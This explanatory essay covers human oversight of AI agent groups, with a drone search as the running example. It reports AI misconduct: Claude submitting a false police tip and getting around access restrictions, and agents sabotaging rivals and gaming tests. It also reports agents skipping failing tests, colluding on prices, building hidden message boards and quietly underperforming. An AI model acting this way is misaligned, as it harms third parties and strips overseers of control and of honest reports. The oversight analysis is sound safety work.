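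If the lead agent does answer, the log should show that the agent made the decision. Otherwise the coordinator may later see that the flight through the gorge was approved and be unable to tell that an agent, rather than a person, approved it.

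## Checking finished work

An agent can ask a person only about problems it recognises. If it misreads a requirement without noticing, the mistake ends up in the finished work, where someone has to find it.

A check can find a mistake only if it would give different results for faulty and correct work. Suppose AI agents are using drones to search a valley for a missing person, and the lead agent reports that the valley is clear. The rescue coordinator can open the coverage map and see that the drones flew over every section, but the map would look the same if the cameras couldn't see through the trees. She would learn more by leaving a jacket under the trees and checking whether the drones report it.

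Suppose a piece of work has a 30 percent chance of containing a fault, and correct work always passes the check. If faulty work passes with probability m, then work that passes has a 0.3m/(0.3m + 0.7) chance of being faulty.

| Chance that faulty work passes (m) | Chance that work which passed is faulty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% |

In the first row, the check takes time and reveals nothing, although the reviewer may feel more confident afterwards.

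### Planted faults that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they looked only at whether the result seemed to work. One recalled paying attention again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then planted faults in the code that an agent wrote for 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python.

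Each participant in the main study completed six short programming tasks, such as adding up the charges and refunds for each member of a club. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic tests before participants could hand it in. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

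The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the tests fail. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but had a silent fault that broke a requirement. The order varied between participants, and everyone saw their results after the first three tasks.

| Task | Silent fault | Participants who repaired it | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
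|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
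| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different at the last step | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39 percent. The rate varied ninefold between tasks, although the rates for each task are rough because each had only 11 or 12 participants. Average confidence that the code met every requirement stayed close to 4 across tasks, and participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault. A manager who asked these reviewers how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about which programs were faulty.

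Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, reopening the requirements or running extra tests.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and repaired the fault.

Participants checked something beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but most of them still handed in faulty code.

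Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. The sixteen people who repaired one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A reviewer who feels she checked less carefully than usual therefore has a good reason to look again, even if she is confident in the result.

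The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably showed who was checking effectively. Keyboard activity was also a poor guide, so an employer who judged reviewers by it might reward the wrong ones. People who repaired a silent fault spent 62 percent of the task without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, while those who missed it spent 43 percent.

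### Where the checks broke down

The refund task shows why so many checks failed. If a member pays 50 dollars and gets it all back, the total should be zero, but the faulty program gives 50. Rerunning the supplied example won't reveal this error, and neither will a sensible-looking test with a cancelled payment, because the program handles cancellations correctly. The reviewer has to test a refund or read the line of code that deals with refunds.

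Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Had a program with a silent fault | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more faults without following this path. The largest loss came when people made general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. Five others had the evidence but misread it.

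These figures break down d, the chance that a reviewer repairs a wrong output. Along the main path, d is the chance of getting revealing evidence (35/71) times the chance of recognising the fault in it (30/35) times the chance of repairing a recognised fault (26/30), or about 0.37. If everyone had obtained the evidence and used it as well as those 35 did, d would have been 0.74. If only those 35 had obtained it, but all of them had recognised and repaired the fault, d would have been 0.49. Helping reviewers choose what to test therefore looks more promising than urging them to look harder, although people who didn't think of the right test might also be worse at interpreting it.

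More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent faults. Beginners repaired 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the comparison doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults.

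After seeing their first results, participants improved from 28 to 51 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks concerned the actual requirements, and participants interpreted the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement fits the earlier evidence that people need to learn whether they were right, though practice could explain part of it. One participant suspected a trap after failing a task, and people may not carry that suspicion into their normal work.

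An obvious fault may also make people more careful briefly. Participants repaired a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This evidence is weak because those 11 cases came from just six people, and overall it made no difference whether the silent fault came before or after the obvious one.

The study probably overstates some people's alertness and understates others'. The agent's code was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, which would make most people suspicious, but nothing serious depended on the result, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason. The paper gives no figure for f, the chance that a reviewer spoils correct work. If f were 0.05, reviewers who repair 39 percent of faults would improve the code only when more than about 11 percent of it was wrong, and counting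 their time would raise that threshold.

### When a computer can check the work

A formal proof is the clearest example of work that people don't have to check step by step. When agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a computer verified every inference. People still had to check that the one-line statement, and the definitions it relied on, meant what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

Some mistakes in a statement are easy to notice because they make it impossible for the agents to prove. For example, a statement that allowed a, b and c to be zero would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem. A reviewer could discover this in a minute by checking whether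 the theorem covers n = 3. She should also have Lean list the assumptions behind the proof, in case an agent assumed a difficult step instead of proving it.

Software tests give the same kind of assurance only if they are complete, meaning that no faulty program could pass them. That is possible when a program has few possible inputs. If a program sets the search priority for 12 sections of stream in three kinds of weather, a computer can try all 36 combinations. A program that handles names, dates and sums of money has too many possible inputs to try them all, so somebody has to choose which ones to test.

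The reviewer then asks which requirement the code could break and still pass the tests, instead of asking whether the code is right. One participant in the programming study noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the fault. Answering this question can be much quicker than reading a long program, but the reviewer needs to understand well what the program is for. Someone should also make sure that the agents can't change the tests, since Reddit users have reported agents that set failing tests to be skipped.

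Most professional work falls somewhere between a formal proof and pure judgement.

| Work | What a computer can establish | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the assumptions | The statement and definitions mean what people intended |
| Program with tests | The tested examples give the expected results | The tests cover the requirements |
| Search of a valley | The drones flew the planned routes | A hiker lying there would have shown up in the images |
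| Contract | The dates and sums agree with each other | The terms serve the client |

For the last kind of work, a reviewer has to produce her own evidence. She can trace a claim to its source, recalculate an important figure, or ask a colleague for an independent answer before showing them the agent's. Even then, she may find nothing wrong with work that should have been better. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks with no disclosure in its output.

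### A doctor's decision before release

Medical advice needs judgement, and an error can do harm as soon as the patient acts on it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, therefore put the doctor's review immediately before the patient receives any advice. Their system, g-AMIE, consists of several agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and works in three stages:

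1. One agent interviews the patient in a text chat. It first collects the symptoms and medical history, then asks questions that could distinguish between the likely diagnoses, and finally lets the patient correct its summary. A second agent checks every message and removes any diagnosis or recommendation meant for this particular patient.
2. A third agent writes a note with the patient's account, the measurable findings, a proposed diagnosis and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
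3. A doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

With g-AMIE, the doctor can review the case after the interview instead of attending the whole interview to approve each question. The patient hears no diagnosis until that review. The design still depends on the second agent to catch any advice given during the interview, because advice it misses reaches the patient unreviewed.

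Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. For comparison, two groups of clinicians did the same interviews and wrote the same kind of notes, also without giving advice. One group was primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced physicians reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both groups without meeting the patients.

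Independent physicians rated g-AMIE above both groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing diagnoses and plans. They also rated the decisions after review as better. The reviewing physicians preferred working with g-AMIE. Reviewing its cases took them less time than complete consultations had taken physicians in earlier work, though comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one.

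The clinicians were probably at a disadvantage, because doctors don't usually interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the less experienced physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more familiar with this way of working. Nearly all the researchers worked for Google, which developed the system.

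The main comparison also measures the agents' contribution rather than the reviewing physician's. Every group had a reviewing physician, so the better decisions in the g-AMIE group show that g-AMIE produced better drafts than the clinicians did under these rules. Measuring what the review added requires comparing g-AMIE's draft with the version the physician released.

The transcript lets the doctor check the note against what the patient said, and the ten doctors who helped design the screen wanted access to it. But it can't reveal a symptom that the agent never asked about, which is one reason for the option of a follow-up consultation. Omissions in the note are also easy to overlook. One note from the study didn't mention that the next steps might require hospital care. Nothing in the text looked wrong, so a doctor would have noticed the omission only by thinking about what should have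 been there.

### Reviewing with the help of an AI

An AI that makes mistakes can still help a reviewer find evidence. In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did better than either the model alone or people without it, a result called complementarity. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a reviewer of finished work rarely has a short list of answers that includes the correct one.

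AI now also reviews records too long for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In July, AI agents helped Anthropic search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests, and the company found three incidents. The search had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The agents couldn't have found this incident by reading more carefully, because they hadn't been given those transcripts.

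Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. At one minute per transcript, one person working full-time would need about 77 years to read those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful check on the method, much like finding planted errors. But a search that misses a quarter of such incidents would still find all four about a third of the time, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Claude might also share a blind spot with the Claude models whose behaviour it was reviewing. People could learn more by reading a random sample of the transcripts that each stage dismissed.

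### A false tip to the police

Even an accurate review can come too late. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of unwanted behaviour on real systems:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token; and
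- using services that shorten web addresses to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

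The best-documented case involves a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the night of 18 July, the model filled in the site's tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch.

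ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had been in their records for 72 days before anyone at Anthropic noticed it.

The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so the tip didn't misdirect an investigation. Officials didn't explain why it was marked as spam. Anthropic says all the cases it has identified had minimal impact. Most of them are hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, both at their request and to protect their systems.

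Unlike the faults in the programming study, this one would have been easy to see without special skill or testing. Anyone who read the message before Claude submitted the form would have known that a language model hadn't seen a suspect in Philadelphia.

The instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and anything destructive, but ABC News notes that they didn't rule out submitting forms. Software that blocked all submissions during these tests would have stopped the tip without anyone having to read the forms. If an agent's job requires it to send forms, a person could approve the ones that go to the police, a court or a hospital and spot-check the rest later.

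The late review was still worth doing because it allowed Anthropic to notify the agencies concerned and begin changing how it trains Claude. The company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Those steps may prevent another false tip, but a review in September couldn't have recovered any time detectives might have spent following up the first one in July.

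## Failures that arise between agents

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was one bad action by one agent, but a group can also produce a wrong result when every agent does its part properly. Suppose a plan divides a stream "at the bridge", but the stream has two bridges. Drone 12's agent stops at the upper one and drone 13's agent starts from the lower one. Both truthfully report that they have finished, but nobody has searched the stretch between the bridges.

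*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". A supervisor who checks agents one at a time can approve each agent's work and still miss a failure that arises between them. Supervising a group therefore also means checking how the work is divided, what is in the agents' shared records and whether their instructions conflict, even when one organisation controls every agent.

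### Duplicated and dropped work

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their working copies of the code the same name. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that couldn't talk to each other had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

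Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how well copies of a model coordinate without communicating. In about 53,000 games, each copy knew only that the other players were the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the result that game theory predicts for players who can't coordinate. Copies did fairly well when the game rewarded choosing the same option. When it rewarded choosing different options, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, because identical reasoning led the copies to the same choice.

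Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly beat the prediction, and Gemini reached the best result in five of seven types of game. But Sinishaw and colleagues left both models out of the games between teams because of cost. In those games, most of the open-weight models fell below 0 once there were three options.

The loss can be large even when the agents don't reason identically. If 40 drones each pick one of 40 sections at random, they cover about 25 sections on average and leave about 15 unsearched. A rule that drone 1 takes section 1, drone 2 takes section 2 and so on covers all 40.

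Work that depends on other agents' work is harder to divide. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared store of code. In groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by staying in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still got most of its changes accepted, though its games, like all the others, were bad.

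Groups did better when one agent's mistake couldn't spoil another's work. In a search of 15 open-source projects, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found more than using either alone.

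### Coordination as a separate skill

A model that does well alone may still coordinate badly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in ALEM, a survival game in which a team explores, makes tools, trades and fights. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another started before time runs out. Teams made up of copies of one model earned only about 6 percent of the possible reward on average.

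On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 percent of the reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2 percent of the reward for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 percent for ordinary tasks and 17.5 percent for coordination. Communication between the agents contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Teams that mixed different models made more progress on ordinary tasks but coordinated worse, so variety may make it harder for agents to act together, even though it helps when people and models answer separately.

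Three of the researchers also played as a team and earned 22.1 percent of the total reward on the hardest setting, using only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. Gemini earned 15.4 percent. However, the researchers had helped create the game, and newer models might close the gap.

### Outdated records and missing caveats

Agents that share a record can destroy each other's work without noticing. Suppose two agents open version 7 of the search map. One marks section 4 as "search again, camera was wet" and saves the map as version 8. The other marks section 9 as clear and saves its own copy, which still has the old entry for section 4. This erases the warning, so nobody will search section 4 again.

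*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this kind of overlapping or outdated permission to change a record as a cause of failure, and notes that blaming a single agent is sometimes a mistake. Telling both agents to be careful wouldn't help much, since each saved a map that was correct based on the information it had. Software can prevent the loss by rejecting any change based on an old version, which forces the second agent to reload the map before saving.

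A caveat can also disappear as agents pass on a result. One agent writes that a section is "probably clear", the next agent's summary leaves out "probably", and the coordinator sees the section marked green. If each of five agents in a chain has a 20 percent chance of dropping the caveat, it reaches the end only about a third of the time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

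Anthropic tested how well models notice a bad source. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough for it to catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

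### Agreement without independent checking

Besides trusting each other too much, agents in a group can ignore the one member who knows better. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these favoured the better one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. For these groups, putting every fact in one shared document before the discussion would probably have helped more than moderating it.

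The largest study of such discussions is by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had groups of open-weight models debate questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, and analysed 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9 percent of these, the agents failed to correct an error. That is less surprising than it sounds, since a debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition left something uncorrected. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative:

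| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent misunderstanding of the question | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in debates that succeeded and debates that failed, so a supervisor who stepped in at every mistake would interrupt many debates that would have succeeded. Early agreement is a better warning sign. When most of the agents started with a wrong answer, the group recovered only about a third of the time. Agents also became more confident during the debate even when they were wrong.

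Increasing a group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. The models were mostly small, and stronger ones may discuss better, but Anthropic's results suggest the problem persists.

### Conflicting goals and collusion

Conflicts can arise even when every agent follows its instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model it studied, for up to four hours per run.

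Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent had first locked the others out. In many runs that ended peacefully, the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a person to step in.

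A truce can still be a bad result for the people involved. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the other two eventually gave up. Anthropic counts this as a truce, although the agents had abandoned two of the three instructions without asking anyone.

Agents can also collude. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Removing the private channel therefore didn't stop the collusion, and someone looking at only one seller's price would have seen nothing unusual.

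Collusion has also happened outside such games. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests set up a hidden message board and attacked another company's systems. Some agents justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing it. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show whether ordinary monitoring would have caught the agents.

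### Classifying and tracing failures

The best-known classification of group failures is MAST, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories, and now covers 1,642 records of runs from seven systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each category with a place where people can put a check:

| Category of failure | Where to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
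| Design of the system | The tasks and roles given to each agent | Two agents both believe the other will check the batteries |
| Misalignment between agents | The handoffs | One agent doesn't pass on that a camera was wet |
| Verification of the task | The criteria for finishing | The search ends when every drone has landed, whether or not it covered its section |

MAST began with older models, and its categories don't cover every failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that occur only when agents work for different people and hold private information. MAST also mostly describes runs that visibly failed, while *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies failures that set off no alarm in a working system and came to light hours to months later.

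Identifying which agent caused a failure, and at which step, is much harder than classifying the failure. The Who&When benchmark requires a tool to name the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start where the failure became visible and trace back through the information that led to it. They search separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves. They then use a model to assess whether fixing each of up to four suspect steps would have prevented the failure.

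| Method | Right agent, hand-built group | Right step, hand-built group | Right agent, automatically built groups | Right step, automatically built groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is the best published result for finding the step, but the method still picks the wrong one at least half the time. A supervisor can use it to choose where to start reading, but shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which agent to shut down or retrain.

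Even these percentages should be read with caution. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three other benchmarks and found that tools could score well without analyzing the failure. In one set of runs, researchers had inserted an error into each log, and the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at that step. Always choosing the last step with written reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had to read the logs, were right 56 to 59 percent of the time. On another benchmark, a simple word-counting program matched GPT-4.1 overall but found only 20 percent of the errors that agents had made naturally, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5 percent. A company should therefore test a tracing tool on its own agents' real failures.

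Good records make tracing easier for people and tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that for every important change, the log should record which agent made it, for which task and attempt, what information the agent had, and whether its permission was still current. With such a log, the coordinator could see that the second agent saved its map from version 7, even if no tool had flagged it.

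### What a random sample can reveal

Nobody can read a million actions, but reading a random sample works well for finding common faults. If 1 percent of actions are faulty, independently of each other, someone who reads 300 randomly chosen actions has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, because the chance that all 300 are fine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If she recognised only 39 percent of the faults she saw, like the participants in the programming study, her chance of recognising at least one would drop to 69 percent, and she would have to read about 770 actions to bring it back to 95 percent.

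Rare faults are another matter, and so are faults that involve more than one action:

| What is wrong among a million actions | Chance that 300 random actions reveal it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 faulty actions | 95% |
| 100 faulty actions | 3% |
| 1 harmful action | 0.03% |
| 10,000 pairs of actions that are wrong only in combination | 0.09% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding the single harmful action, she would need to read 950,000 of the million. It is better to prevent such actions with a block or an approval step. The last row describes cases like the two bridges, where the reader has to see both reports to notice the gap. Even if there are 10,000 such pairs, she will almost certainly not draw both reports from any one pair.

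How an overseer draws the sample also matters. Suppose 100 agents take 100 actions each, and one agent gets every action wrong. Checking 300 actions picked at random gives her about a 95 percent chance of finding a fault, while reading the complete logs of three randomly chosen agents gives her a 3 percent chance. Copies of a model may also all go wrong when they meet the same new situation, so finding no faults in the morning is weak evidence that the agents will work correctly in the afternoon.

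She should look for coordination failures by sampling pieces of the result instead of the agents' actions. She could pick 10 of the 40 sections and read everything the agents recorded about each one. If the group had missed 5 sections, she would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of them. A program that compared the flight paths with the map could check all 40.

### Where a person helps and where tools help more

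Shared tools work better than human supervision for failures that happen often and follow a clear rule. Long before a supervisor notices a problem, a program can reject an outdated map or limit each agent to one request per second. Access to evidence halved the failure rate in the debates, and a shared platform rescued the first Fermat run. None of these studies directly compared a tool with a human supervisor, but a supervisor with limited attention could hardly check every change to a shared record.

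People can add more by deciding who is responsible for what before the agents start, including putting one agent in charge of the connections between parts, such as the stretch between two bridges. People are also better placed than the agents to settle conflicts between instructions. In the programming experiment, someone with authority over all three tasks could have ended the conflict with one sentence specifying which language to use. The agents could work out a compromise, but they couldn't know which of the three users should get their way.

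In some cases, a lead agent can do all of this instead of a person. A lead agent ran the second Fermat proof without human steering, though people had supplied the milestones and a computer checked every step. Cemri and colleagues also report that giving the lead agent the final say raised one software-writing group's success rate by 9.4 percent, and that adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 percent.

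Elsewhere, having a leader made less difference. Naming one agent as chief executive barely changed the results of Anthropic's game-building groups. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, a hierarchy made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall. A more capable leader may not help either. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that on some tasks a strong model paired with a weak one did worse than two weak models, apparently because the weak model couldn't follow the strong one's guidance.

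A lead agent also creates a risk, because one mistake in its instructions reaches every helper. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead made them more inclined to defer to other agents, which would make helpers less likely to question a bad order. It therefore seems sensible to let the lead divide and schedule the work, but have a person or a separate program check the result against the original goal.

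The power to stop the whole group shouldn't depend on the lead agent, since the lead may be the source of the problem. Stopping agents one at a time may not work, because the others can carry on or restart what the supervisor shut down. OpenAI once unknowingly cleared its agents' hidden message board, and the agents later set it up again. The stop control also has to be out of the agents' reach, since agents in the programming experiment locked each other's accounts. The rescue coordinator needs a stop control that ends the work safely, such as by sending every drone back to its landing site instead of cutting the power in mid-air. She can test it in a practice search.

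## What makes human control of an agent group meaningful

The rescue coordinator needs more than a stop control to answer for what her drones do. If she can halt 200 drones but doesn't know why they are flying where they are, she can't explain the outcome to a family afterwards. Meaningful human control is the set of conditions under which she could explain it. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention once launched.

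### From weapons to a theory of control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections to autonomous weapons. The weapons may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Some critics think it is wrong for a machine to decide who lives and dies, however well it does so. And if a weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody whom the victims or a court could fairly hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The campaign group Article 36 combined these concerns in the principle that future weapons must preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

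Human control is called "meaningful" to distinguish it from a token human presence. Armed forces often require only that an operator be somewhere in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this requirement too loose because the operator typically has little time and limited information, and tends to accept what the machine proposes.

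The principle of meaningful human control won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures properly before they deploy a weapon.

The phrase has since spread to everyday agents, and its meaning still varies. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit forums during their first active week. On a forum for people who run their own agents, control meant permissions, limits and ways to undo an action. On a forum about a social network for agents, people worried more about whether to trust an agent's posts and who was responsible for them. The study covered only 698 discussions, and a single analyst sorted the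 topics into themes, but it suggests that two people who both demand human control may want different things.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Under this theory, a person is responsible only if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

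Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They derive two conditions, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

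Tracking depends on what the system would do if the situation were different. In one example, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gets them all right, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a system can do what its user wants for a reason that will no longer hold when the situation changes.

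*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking concerns how well a machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and goals. In engineering, control usually concerns how directly a person's actions cause the machine's movements. By the tracking standard, someone who gave one instruction an hour ago may have more control than someone with a hand on the joystick.

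Tracing can also lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

An action can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both, and is clearly to blame for that reason. Good results also don't show that anyone is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system that fails to track human reasons isn't under meaningful human control, however efficient it is.

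### One sentence and 200 drones

Suppose a flood has cut off a town and the coordinator has 200 drones. She tells the lead agent, "Find everyone who is trapped, and start with the people least able to get out by themselves." The lead agent turns this instruction into a search order and a route for every drone.

To do so, it needs something the drones can measure in place of "least able to get out". If it chooses body heat, the drones will go first to people on roofs, because thermal cameras can see them. They will reach the care home last, because its residents are waiting indoors on the top floor. If the home had been empty that day, the same orders would have seemed to work.

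The coordinator can test for this beforehand by changing one fact at a time in a simulation:

| Change | What should happen to the orders |
|---|---|
| The care home has already been evacuated | The drones search other buildings first |
| A group of warm shapes turns out to be cattle | That field moves down the list |
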